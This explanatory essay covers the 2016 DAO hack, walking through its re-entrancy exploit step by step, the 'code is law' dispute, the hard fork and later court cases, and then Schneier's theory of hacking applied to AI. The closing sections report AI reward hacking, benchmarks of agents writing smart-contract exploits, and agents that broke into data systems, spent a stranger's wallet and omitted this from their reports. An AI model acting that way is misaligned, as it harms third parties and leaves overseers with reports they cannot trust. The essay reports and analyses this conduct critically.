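# The 2016 DAO hack as a precedent for rule exploitation and code without an owner

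## What The DAO was and how it was drained

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a computer program on Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015. It had no managers or staff. In the spring of 2016, people invested about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in the fund and were to vote on which projects it would back. On 17 June 2016, before the fund had backed any projects, someone took roughly a third of the money using only operations that the program allowed. Most of the Ethereum network later changed its software to undo the result. The case bears on whether someone who follows a system's rules against their purpose has broken them, and on who answers for software that nobody owns. People now ask both questions about AI as well.

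A blockchain is a record of transactions kept by many computers, which must agree on every change. Nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry, because the other computers would reject the altered copy. The computers that maintain Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, mainly check payments. As DuPont (2017) explains, Ethereum's computers also run programs, and users pay for the computing in ether.

A program of this kind, called a smart contract, is stored on the blockchain and holds and moves money by its own rules. It has an account, as a person does, and a payment into that account can set its code running. So when one smart contract pays another, the recipient's code may run before the payer's code has finished. The exploit depended on this. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) pointed out that a bug in a desktop program may make it crash, whereas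 a bug in a smart contract may make money unrecoverable, and developers cannot easily update the contract.

### The fund

DAO stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation", a general term for any organisation that runs through smart contracts. Slock.it, a small German company, began work on a framework for such organisations in June 2015, and Christoph Jentzsch of Slock.it published the white paper in March 2016. The code was open for anyone to use. An unnamed person or group used it to launch The DAO, according to CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016).

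The sale ran from 30 April to 28 May 2016 and raised about 12 million ether. Each DAO Token gave its buyer a vote and a share in the fund. For the first two weeks, 100 tokens cost 1 ether, and the price then rose in steps to 1.5 ether. Two days before the sale closed, Mark and colleagues estimated that the fund held about 16% of all the ether in existence and called the sale the largest crowdfunding event in history. The size of that share helps explain why the hack became a problem for Ethereum as a whole.

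Anyone who wanted money from The DAO had to submit a proposal. Token holders then had at least 14 days to vote, and each vote was weighted by the number of tokens the holder had. A proposal passed with a simple majority if turnout was high enough. The required turnout ranged from 20% of tokens for small requests to 53% for very large ones.

A bloc with 53% of the fund's tokens could vote to send everyone's ether to itself. One safeguard was human gatekeepers, and another was the split, which let a holder who disliked where the fund was heading leave with a proportional share of the ether. The holder filed a special proposal, waited seven days, and then called a function named splitDAO, which moved the share into a new "child DAO" running the same code. The ether could not leave the child DAO during its 27-day creation period. After that, the holder could propose and approve a payment of the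 ether to themselves. Despite these delays, a holder who had not voted on a threatening proposal, and who started a split at least seven days before that proposal's deadline, ran no risk of paying for it.

### The warnings

Mark and colleagues published their call for a moratorium on 26 May, while the sale was still open. They wanted The DAO to fund nothing until someone had repaired its rules. They raised seven concerns about incentives, several of which centred on the split.

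A holder who voted on a proposal, either way, could not split or sell until voting closed. If the proposal passed, that holder could only withdraw a share of whatever was left. Someone who thought a proposal was bad therefore did better to leave than to vote no, so the opposition would look weaker than it was. Mark and colleagues described how a large investor could exploit this with an "ambush", adding a mass of yes votes at the last moment to a proposal that served only that investor. In a "stalking attack", someone would follow a departing holder into the new child DAO by buying tokens there during its creation period. With 53% of the tokens, the stalker could block the holder from ever taking the ether out, and could demand a ransom.

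The attacker in June used a different flaw, a programming error called re-entrancy, which lets an outside program call a function again before the first call has updated the accounts. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares it to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the money and only then deducts the amount. A customer who can ask again before the deduction gets paid twice. Sirer recalls that a colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned of the danger in August 2014, almost two years before The DAO existed.

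In June 2016, word of the attack reached The DAO through people who happened to read one another's posts, CoinDesk reported at the time. A programmer mentioned the attack on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Peter Vessenes, founder of the Blockchain Foundation, wrote about it on 9 June. Developers of Maker, another Ethereum project, read his post, tried the attack on their own code and found that it worked. A member of The DAO's forum saw their report and confirmed that The DAO's code had the same flaw in the part meant to pay dividends.

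Slock.it responded within a day or so. On 12 June its chief operating officer, Stephan Tual, published a post whose title began "No DAO funds at risk". According to the security company WithSecure (2016), Tual accepted that the bug existed in Maker's similar framework but held that The DAO was safe, because the faulty code paid out rewards from investments and The DAO had not made any. Slock.it announced a repair the next day and left it to the fund's 23,000 voting members to adopt. An ordinary proposal needed at least 14 days of voting, so a repair on that timetable could not have been in force by 17 June.

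It is hard to establish how much the original code had been checked. Slock.it had announced a review by the security firm Deja vu Security, but the only report Slock.it linked to was three pages long, according to Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016). The firm declined to discuss its work without the client's consent.

### The exploit, step by step

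Phil Daian, then a doctoral student at Cornell, reconstructed the attack from the code and the public transaction record within about a day. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, located the fault in the order in which splitDAO did its work:

1. It calculated how much ether the departing holder was due.
2. It sent that ether to the child DAO.
3. It paid the holder any reward still owing, which meant sending a payment to the holder's own account.
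4. It set the holder's token balance to zero.

The order of the steps makes no difference for a holder with an ordinary account, but the attacker's account was a smart contract. The payment in step 3 ran the contract's code, which called splitDAO again. The new call began at step 1 while the old one was still waiting at step 3. The balance had not yet changed, so the function calculated the same sum, sent it to the child DAO a second time, and paid the reward again, which triggered another call.

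The calculation in step 1 was:

payment = holder's tokens × ether in the split ÷ total tokens

The last two quantities came from the split proposal, which recorded them once. They did not change as ether left the fund, so the payment did not shrink during the attack.

Suppose a fund has issued 1,000,000 tokens and holds 10,000 ether, and a holder with 1,000 tokens splits off into a child DAO. The payment due is 1,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 10 ether. If the holder's program makes the function run 30 times, one call inside another, each run uses the same balance of 1,000 tokens and sends another 10 ether, so the child DAO receives 300 ether. If the function instead calculated the payment, set the balance to zero and then sent the ether, the first run would still send 10 ether, but later runs would send nothing because they would calculate the payment from a balance of zero.

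| Run | Balance found (pay first) | Ether sent | Balance found (update first) | Ether sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 30 | 1,000 each time | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 300 | | 10 |

In the real attack, Ethereum's limit on how deeply calls can nest restricted each round to about 30 times the attacker's share. Once the innermost call finished, all the waiting calls would finish too, each reaching step 4, which would normally have left the attacker with no tokens and no way to start again. To avoid this, the attacker's program used The DAO's ordinary transfer function to move its tokens to a second account before the calls unwound, so step 4 emptied an account that was already empty. The second account was also a smart contract with the same attack code, so it could start the process again. In the invented example, eleven such rounds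 would take 3,300 of the 10,000 ether, about a third of the fund, for a holder who owned a thousandth of it.

Slock.it's assurance failed for a reason that is easy to miss. It was true that The DAO had no investment rewards to pay. But the code did not check for that before paying. It would send a reward of zero, and a payment of zero still set the recipient's program running. The reward was only the trigger, and the ether left through the split. (As it happened, the reward account held a trivial sum, and the transaction record shows the attacker's two programs collecting 0.00000002 ether at a time, once for every repeated call.)

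The proposed repair would not have stopped the attack either, because Slock.it had corrected the order of steps in the reward function but not in splitDAO. Each function looked tolerable on its own, and the danger came from one calling the other, which probably explains why so many reviewers missed it. Hacking, Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* mentions that those reviewers included the designer of Solidity, the language the code was written in.

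The attack was also under way before Tual posted his assurance. The attacker entered through an ordinary split proposal, number 59, titled "Lonely, so Lonely". Split proposals had to stay open for a week, so for an attack on 17 June this one must have been public by 10 June, two days before Tual's post.

### The money and the 27-day lock

Over a few hours, the attacker moved about 3.64 million ether into a child DAO. The ether was stuck there because the child DAO ran the same code as its parent, including a 27-day creation period that the attacker could not skip. The same day, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that even if nobody did anything, the attacker could not withdraw any ether for about 27 days.

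The slow exit had been one of the design's less popular features, and Sirer writes that it was the first warning sign, ahead of anything technical. On the day of the attack, it also stopped honest holders from withdrawing their ether directly. They could only split into child DAOs with the same flaw and the same waiting period, and the attacker had voted yes on other pending splits and so could follow them in. But the delay also made a remedy possible. Two days after the attack, Buterin, in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), credited it with greatly limiting the damage and recommended waiting periods as a general defence against theft. The 27 days ran out around 14 July. The attacker still needed a further proposal in the child DAO to get the ether out, and had not managed to do so by 20 July, when most of the network adopted the hard fork that returned the money.

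An attacker able to find this flaw presumably knew about the lock, which has led some people to suspect that the attacker profited instead by betting that the price of ether would fall. Techdirt noted the theory but found no proof of it. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, recorded a drop in the price from over $21 to $12.93 in about a day.

That drop is the main reason accounts differ on the size of the loss. The 3.64 million ether was worth about $76 million at $21 each and about $47 million at $12.93. WithSecure's $53 million, Techdirt's $54 million and Morris and Sirer's $60 million all fall between the two, and each is defensible at the price at some point that day. The Hacking, Distributed post gives a lower figure, $40 million, because it used an early count of just over 2 million ether. Protos, in *The DAO hacked again, but this time it’s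 the good guys*, valued the 3.64 million ether at close to $8 billion in 2026, so the amount in ether is the safer number to use.

The attacker's identity remains unsettled. In February 2022 the journalist Laura Shin, working with the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, claimed to have identified the attacker from transaction records. The person she named denied it, as The Block reported in *New research claims to identify the man who hacked The DAO* (2022). No criminal charges over the attack have been publicly reported.

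## Did the attacker break a rule?

The attacker broke no rule that Ethereum enforced. The DAO's code accepted every call the attacker made, and the network's computers processed each one like any other transaction. People dispute whether the investors had agreed to anything beyond the code and, if so, who could enforce it.

### The attacker's defence

On 18 June 2016, the day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker posted an open letter on Pastebin, a site for sharing text. In a passage that Morris quoted, the writer said they had "carefully examined the code of The DAO" and decided to take part after finding a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether. The writer thanked The DAO for the "reward" of 3,641,694 ether and supposed that the feature was meant to encourage people to create child DAOs. The writer also claimed that a law firm had found that this complied with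 US criminal and tort law, IBTimes UK reported, and called any fork a "seizure of my legitimate and rightful Ether".

The letter may be a hoax. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin distrusted its digital signature because the first byte didn't match any encoding he knew of. Nobody has publicly proved who wrote the letter. But its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, and The DAO's own website gave that argument some support.

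Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* reproduced the website's terms at length. Those terms said that the code on the blockchain set out the terms of "The DAO Creation", and that no other document could add obligations or guarantees. Plain-English descriptions were provided "for educational purposes", and if one conflicted with the code, "The DAO's code controls". Buyers expressly agreed to the terms in the code, and anyone who did not understand those terms was not supposed to take part. On a literal reading, an investor who expected the split to pay each holder a proportional share had relied on an educational description, and the binding term was whatever splitDAO did.

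Sirer, who had co-written the call for a moratorium three weeks earlier, went further in a post on Hacking, Distributed. He argued that calling something a bug requires a specification, an independent statement of what the program should do. The DAO had none, and its code had hardly any comments. The code was therefore the only statement of its terms, and the attacker had read it better than the developers had. Sirer was sure that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it and told the attacker that this was how programmed money worked. Since the attacker had won instead, he wrote, "the only consistent response is to call it a job well done".

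This is a good argument, but it has flaws. The website's terms also warned buyers that contributors might introduce "weaknesses or bugs" and that they might lose their ether to unforeseen attacks. If the code were correct by definition, it could not contain bugs, so whoever drafted the warning had some other standard in mind. The warning does suggest that investors accepted a risk of loss, but accepting that risk is different from giving an attacker permission to take their ether.

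The notes that Slock.it published with its code are an even bigger problem for the attacker. The letter's author claimed the ether "through the terms of a smart contract", but Slock.it had explained in the notes that "contract" was only a programming convention, and that using the software did not in itself create a legally binding contract anywhere. Bitcoin Magazine thought the attacker might have complied with every term, but that it was unclear whether any of the terms were binding.

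Sirer's premise is also too strong, because the code did contain evidence of its purpose. The split cancelled a holder's tokens after paying for them, which makes sense only if each token was to be paid out once. The attacker evidently understood this, having moved the tokens before they could be cancelled. This evidence is far less than a formal specification, but it is enough to recognise the result as a mistake. Later in the same post, Sirer himself referred to "a thief" draining The DAO.

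### Two meanings of "code is law"

People who defended the attacker often quoted the phrase "code is law". The American law professor Lawrence Lessig had popularised it in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), but he used it to mean that software regulates what people do, alongside statutes, social norms and prices. For example, a site that demands a password keeps strangers out whether or not any statute forbids them to enter. Lessig argued that because code governs people, the public should care who writes it and which values it serves, and legislators may sometimes need to step in.

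In its blockchain sense, "code is law" means that whatever a smart contract permits is legitimate, so nobody should undo the result. Lessig's original claim describes how code controls behavior. The DAO supports this claim, since the 27-day lock held the attacker's ether more reliably than a court order against an anonymous person could have. The blockchain version is a claim about what people ought to accept, and it holds only if everyone who bought tokens had agreed to be bound by the code, including its errors.

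### The case for reversal

Supporters of reversal rejected that premise. The split was meant to protect a minority, and the attacker used it to take other people's shares. Thousands of people had bought tokens expecting a split to work as it was ordinarily understood, and few of them could have found a flaw that professional reviewers had missed.

This view has some support in law. As Bitcoin Magazine explained, courts usually assume that people understood the terms they accepted, but may refuse to enforce terms that are unconscionably unfair to a party with no bargaining power. Courts also ask what a reasonable person would have taken an agreement to mean. They may stop one side from profiting from a mistake it knew the other side was making, and the attacker plainly knew of the mistake here.

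A few days after the attack, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether into child DAOs so that nobody else could steal it. They meant to give it back. If anything the code permits is legitimate, the theft and the rescue were equally legitimate, since the operations were the same. Most people in the Ethereum community thought the two were obviously different because of what each party intended to do with the money. A strict believer in the slogan can consistently reply that both parties played by the rules, but then the investors have no complaint against either.

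The other argument for reversal was that the hack threatened Ethereum itself. The attacker held about 4.4% of all ether. Ethereum's developers planned to move to proof of stake, in which people who lock up ether get to validate transactions, so a large hostile holding might one day have meant influence over the network. Opponents compared reversal to a bank bailout, which rescues a large victim when smaller ones would get no help. They could also point to Buterin's first announcement, which said that the problem was specific to The DAO and that "Ethereum itself is perfectly safe". I find the argument about Ethereum the weaker of the two only if "safe" means that the software works, because a loss of confidence could have hurt a young currency just as badly as a software fault.

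### From soft fork to hard fork

Buterin's announcement also proposed the first remedy, a soft fork, which tightens a blockchain's rules so that some previously valid transactions become invalid. From about block 1,760,000, the network would have rejected any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would have frozen the ether, including that of honest holders, while people decided what to do next, but it would not have reversed any transactions.

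On 28 June Sirer and two students, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, pointed out a serious flaw in the plan. Ethereum normally charges for computing even when a transaction fails, which stops people from flooding the network with useless work. Under the soft fork, miners (the computers that then assembled new blocks) would have had to run a transaction to see whether it touched The DAO and, if it did, discard it without collecting a fee. An attacker could have sent them endless heavy computations without paying, by ending each one with a forbidden call. The developers dropped the soft fork.

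The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the network if some computers refuse it, and there was little time to carry it out. Slock.it's Stephan Tual told Motherboard that The DAO would be "a moving target" after 21 July, when the attacker could first split again and move the ether to addresses the fork would not cover.

In mid-July, ether holders voted on the fork, with one vote for each ether. Holders of 4.5 million ether took part, or 5.5% of the roughly 82 million in existence. About 87% of the votes favoured the fork. A single address supplied around a quarter of the yes votes, though the yes side would have won by about five to one without it. The vote was a poor measure of what the community wanted because it came at short notice, gave larger holders more say, and let people with money in The DAO vote on their own refunds. The developers used the result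 to choose the default setting in their software, but operators could still opt out.

The hard fork took effect on 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000. The new software moved the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a refund contract, where holders could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. The fork left the attacker's transactions in the record and changed only the balances, through a transfer that no account holder had signed and that Ethereum's existing rules did not allow.

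If whatever the code permits is legitimate, and anyone may choose which code to run, then the fork was legitimate too. Its opponents answered that investors had relied on the rules in force when they paid, and that those rules are worth little if a majority can rewrite them afterwards. Sirer had raised this worry on the day of the attack, when he questioned what advantage smart contracts have over paper ones if people can reverse them.

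### The chain that kept the result

Some miners and users refused the new software and kept running the old chain, which became known as Ethereum Classic. They wanted a record that no majority could alter, however good its reasons. Anyone who had held ether before the fork had the same amount on both chains afterward, so the attacker lost the ether on Ethereum but kept about 3.64 million ETC, Ethereum Classic's currency.

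*The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) reported that the attacker was able to sell some of the ETC by early September. ETC then traded at less than $2, so the whole holding was worth at most about $7 million. The volunteers who had rescued the rest of the fund also had ETC. In August they sent 2.9 million of it to the exchange Poloniex to convert into ether, but Poloniex froze most of it and returned it only at the end of the month. The volunteers then set up a refund contract on Ethereum Classic. Many investors' refunds therefore depended on people's decisions even on the chain whose users had rejected intervention.

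### Later refusals

If the fork had set a general precedent, Ethereum should have reversed other large losses. It has had two conspicuous chances.

In November 2017, a user took control of shared code that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, then deleted it, apparently by accident. This froze about 514,000 ether. Nobody had gained anything or argued that the owners deserved to lose their money, so the case for a repair was in some ways stronger than The DAO's. A proposal in April 2018 would have restored the code. In a coin vote, about 55% opposed it and 39% supported it, and Ethereum never adopted it.

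In February 2025 thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion, including some 401,000 ether, from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the wallet software Bybit's staff used, so the staff approved a different transfer from the one shown on their screens. Some prominent figures in the industry called for a reversal. Ethereum developers replied that the thieves had moved the money at once and that undoing the theft would disrupt many unrelated transactions. In 2016 the ether taken from the DAO had stayed for a month in accounts that anyone could identify.

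The DAO also held roughly 15% of all ether, while the Parity freeze affected about 0.5% and the Bybit theft even less. The 2016 fork looks like an exception that depended on an unusually large loss, a very young network and a convenient delay. Other blockchains have been more willing to intervene. Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, hard-forked to recover $9 million from a hack of the trading service Balancer, as DL News noted in *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

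### The defence in US courts

No court has ruled on the attack on The DAO. Two later prosecutions in New York have tested a similar defence, and although the defendants won in both, neither victory established that "code is law".

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service run by smart contracts. He traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's token, MNGO, and then borrowed against his inflated position. Prosecutors said he had no intention of repaying. Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

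Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025, for different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because the conduct had too little connection with New York, where prosecutors had brought the charges. He did not approve of the conduct in doing so, and he left prosecutors to decide whether to pursue those charges again, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

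The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for lack of evidence that he had made a false statement. Mango had no terms of service and did not require borrowers to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge wrote. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the platform measured its value automatically. This reasoning comes closer to accepting the defence, because whether Eisenberg had lied depended on what the code required of users. But the judge did not extend it to his trades on other exchanges. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) noted that Mango's code could shape what its own users expected but could not excuse manipulation elsewhere.

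Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a December 2025 brief, they argued that "borrow" plainly implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral, DL News reported. They also compared Mango's algorithm to the software that banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could change or pause it, as they did after the exploit. That last point would have been harder to make about The DAO, which nobody could pause. No decision appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

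The other case, now over, involved the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who took about $25 million in 12 seconds from traders on Ethereum in April 2023. The traders used bots that spot someone's pending purchase, buy first to push up the price, and sell immediately afterwards at that person's expense. The brothers lured the bots with bait transactions and exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software used by most of Ethereum's validators, the computers that check new transactions.

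The brothers first argued that they had no fair notice that their conduct was a crime. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the charges on that ground, saying it needed more facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025). Prosecutors argued, among other things, that the brothers had falsely posed as honest validators. The advocacy group Coin Center objected in a brief that "honest" validation means only obeying the rules in the protocol's software. After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

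On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. She found no evidence of a material misrepresentation and said they had not traded on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She expressly left open whether the conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. Prosecutors cannot appeal, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the ban on double jeopardy protects an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

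Exploiting a smart contract can still lead to prison. In 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

Under the reasoning in the two acquittals, a wire fraud charge against The DAO's attacker would have faced the same difficulty. The attacker made no obvious false statement, and The DAO's terms stated that the code prevailed, while Mango was silent on the point. An article in Bitcoin Magazine suggested that theft and conversion (the civil wrong of taking someone else's property) might fit better than fraud. But because the investors had already handed their ether to The DAO, the article said, they could probably bring a conversion claim only on The DAO's behalf.

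## Schneier's account of hacking and its extension to AI

The judges in both New York acquittals looked for a false statement. That test is of little help when someone defeats a system's purpose without lying or breaking an enforced rule. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, calls such conduct a hack. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. In a companion definition, he adds that a hack is clever and comes at the expense of some other part of the system.

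Schneier distinguishes hackers, who follow a system's rules but subvert their intent, from cheats, who break them. People can therefore hack any set of rules, whether or not it runs on a computer. One of his examples is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a tax arrangement in which a technology company would assign its intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, then use Irish and Dutch companies to shift the profits to places with little or no tax. The arrangement worked because of how several countries' tax laws interacted, and no legislature had meant to allow it.

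### A permitted act can still be a hack

The attack on The DAO fits this definition well. The code accepted every call, although Slock.it had designed the split to pay out each token only once, and the extra ether came from other holders' shares. It is less clear whether the designers had anticipated the attack. By 12 June they knew about re-entrancy and believed it did not put the fund's money at risk, so they had foreseen this type of flaw but missed the instance the attacker used.

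"The code allowed it" cannot settle whether the attack was legitimate, because the same is true of every hack. One system can also allow what another forbids. Schneier counts the 2017 theft of 147 million people's data from the credit agency Equifax as a hack because the intruders used a flaw in the agency's software, even though the law prohibited the theft. Similarly, The DAO's code could permit a withdrawal that a court would call theft.

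Calling the DAO attack a hack doesn't mean condemning the attacker. *Hacking and the Social Contract* (Mayer-Schönberger, 2023), a review in *Science* of Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), stressed that hacks are neither good nor bad in themselves. Children playing Disney's online game Club Penguin got around a ban on free text by arranging their characters' bodies into letters. Basketball leagues tried to ban the dunk, then accepted it because fans liked it. The volunteers' rescue of The DAO's remaining ether was also a hack.

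In his post on Hacking, Distributed, Sirer also doubted that the attack qualified as a hack, because the DAO had no formal specification. This is a fair challenge to a definition that depends on what designers intended, and Schneier admits that his is subjective. But tax laws have no formal specification either, and people can still infer their purpose. The definition works less well for flaws that designers know about and leave in place. Critics had publicly described the "stalking attack" on departing holders in May 2016. If someone had carried it out in June, the designers could hardly have called it unforeseen. On a strict reading, it would therefore not have been a hack, even though its victims would have been no better off.

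The book's larger subject is what happens after a hack. In *Book Bite*, his summary of the book, Schneier explains that whoever governs a system either changes the rules to stop a hack or lets it become normal. For example, Formula 1's rules didn't specify the number of wheels when a team introduced a six-wheeled car, and the governing body later required four. Where no such body exists, courts can decide. Neither this summary nor the 2021 essay mentions The DAO, but both outcomes occurred there. Most of Ethereum's users reversed the hack through the hard fork, while those who stayed on Ethereum Classic let it stand.

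Schneier also argues that the rich and powerful hack most effectively, because they can buy expertise and can influence the people who decide which hacks to accept. Mayer-Schönberger thinks the book relies too heavily on this explanation. The DAO hack partly supports his criticism, since it required skill and some tokens but no political influence. Wealth mattered more on the victims' side, since Ethereum reversed The DAO's large loss but not Parity's much smaller one.

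### Why AI systems find loopholes

Schneier extends his account to AI by starting from ordinary requests. Someone who asks a colleague for coffee doesn't specify that the colleague shouldn't bring a truckload of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger. Nobody could list every such exception, so a stated goal is always incomplete. This rarely matters between people, because the listener fills the gaps with context and goodwill.

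An AI system trained to maximise a score learns from that score and may have little other context. If it happens to find an unwanted way to raise the score, training reinforces that behaviour just as it would the intended one. The result is reward hacking, in which an AI reaches its stated goal in a way its designers did not want.

In one of Schneier's examples, from 2018, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture. He trained an AI to control it, rewarding the AI whenever the vacuum avoided hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum had no sensors on its back, so the AI learned to drive it backwards. In another, researchers wanted an AI to stack blocks and measured success by the height of one block's bottom face, so the AI flipped the block upside down.

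The programmer cared about collisions but measured sensor presses. Slock.it wanted to pay each token once, but its code checked a balance. Each rule tested a proxy that could be satisfied without achieving the intended goal.

Schneier describes two dangers. The first is that someone may instruct an AI to find loopholes, for example by giving it the world's tax codes and asking for profitable ones. The second is that an AI may exploit a loophole while pursuing some other goal, which he considers more dangerous because people might never find out. His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The engineers knew they were cheating, but Schneier argues that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at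 the same design without anyone knowing.

### Testing the 2021 forecast

In 2021 Schneier expected AI to hack financial systems first. He reasoned that an AI needs formal rules, a goal and feedback on its performance to search for loopholes, and that finance comes closest to providing all three. He imagined an AI with live market data, the relevant laws and the goal of maximum legal profit, and guessed that such a system was not far off. He thought ambiguity would protect sports and legislatures for longer, because their workings would be hard to translate into code.

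Elsewhere in the essay, he says that loose social norms leave more loopholes than rigid rules do. The two claims are compatible because an ambiguous system may have more loopholes even though a machine has a harder time checking whether it has found one.

It is easy to check whether an attack on a smart contract works. The rules are public code, the program holds the money, and an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task) can rehearse the attack on a copy of the blockchain and see at once whether its balance went up. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by MATS and the AI company Anthropic, used these properties to build a test called SCONE-bench in 2025. It contains 405 smart contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's source code, a simulated blockchain and an hour to write a profitable exploit.

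Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. Some of those exploits may have been in the models' training data, so a better test is the 34 contracts that people attacked after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of them, for a simulated $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92% of that value, so the total depends heavily on which contracts happened to hold a lot of money.

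Xiao and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, and their exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. One flaw resembled The DAO's. A function meant only to estimate a user's rewards also credited the user with tokens, so the agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens. The other flaw let anyone withdraw fees meant for a token's creator. Four days after the agent found it, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

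Later tests found higher success rates in some conditions, though the results are not directly comparable. In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, which uses 120 flaws from past audits. The best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected subset but detected only 45.6% of the flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that detection results were unstable and cautioned that memorisation may have inflated the scores, since most of the audited code was old enough to be in the models' training data.

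*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger collection of 541 real exploits. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection and 43.7% on exploitation, at an average cost of $2.39 per exploitation case. In the exploitation task, agents already knew which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had. An attacker who has to find the flaw first faces a harder job, though newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5. Re-entrancy, the flaw behind The DAO's loss, still accounted for 9% of the exploits, which date from 2020 to 2026.

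Attackers may already be using these abilities. In July 2026, the blockchain project Secret Network lost $4.7 million from a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. According to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), the attackers used AI tools to exploit flaws in old code.

Schneier was right that AI would become good at exploiting formal financial rules, but it is harder to tell whether this happened in finance first. Xiao and colleagues chose smart contracts partly because they could put a price on each exploit, and nobody can score a new tax loophole so quickly. The features that make smart contracts easy to attack also make attacks on them easy to measure, so we would see more evidence from finance even if AI were finding loopholes elsewhere. Current models also read ordinary language, so people no longer have to translate rules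 into code for them. Ambiguity now protects a system mainly by delaying feedback. An agent can test a smart contract exploit in seconds, but a company may wait years to learn whether a court accepts its reading of a tax law.

### When nobody asks for a hack

The agents in these tests had instructions to attack. Schneier worried more about AI that exploits a loophole while doing something else, and OpenAI's models have since come close to this. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reported that models asked to look up public data broke into the live systems and took non-public records. This goes further than the backwards vacuum, because breaking into a system violates rules outside the task as well as the task's purpose.

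Kovacs also described a model that had no funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report. Schneier had expected that an AI wouldn't realise when it was hacking. The omission makes that assumption less safe, though it doesn't prove that the model understood it had done something wrong. It also means that people can't rely on an agent's own account to learn how it finished a task.

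### Adjudication and patching

Schneier's remedy is to keep people able to judge hacks and to make rules easier to fix. He had made the first point about blockchains for years. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, Schneier (2019) warned that a bug in a smart contract could cost its users all their money, with no recourse. Two years later, someone took $31 million from the blockchain company MonoX by swapping a token for itself. The software lowered the token's price for the sale, then overwrote the lower price with a higher one for the purchase. In *Smart Contract Bug Results in $31 Million Loss* (2021), Schneier blamed the lack of an "adjudication protocol" and called human adjudication vital. When SCONE-bench appeared, he repeated in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) that a human process is a security feature.

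Some people who bought DAO tokens wanted no such feature. In *Contracts, Code, and Complexity*, Ou preferred to let the attacker keep the ether, despite having lost some in the attack. Ou had accepted the risk of losing money to the code, but "did not sign up for third-party adjudication". This position is consistent, but it works less well as a rule for everyone, because many investors had not understood the risk they were taking.

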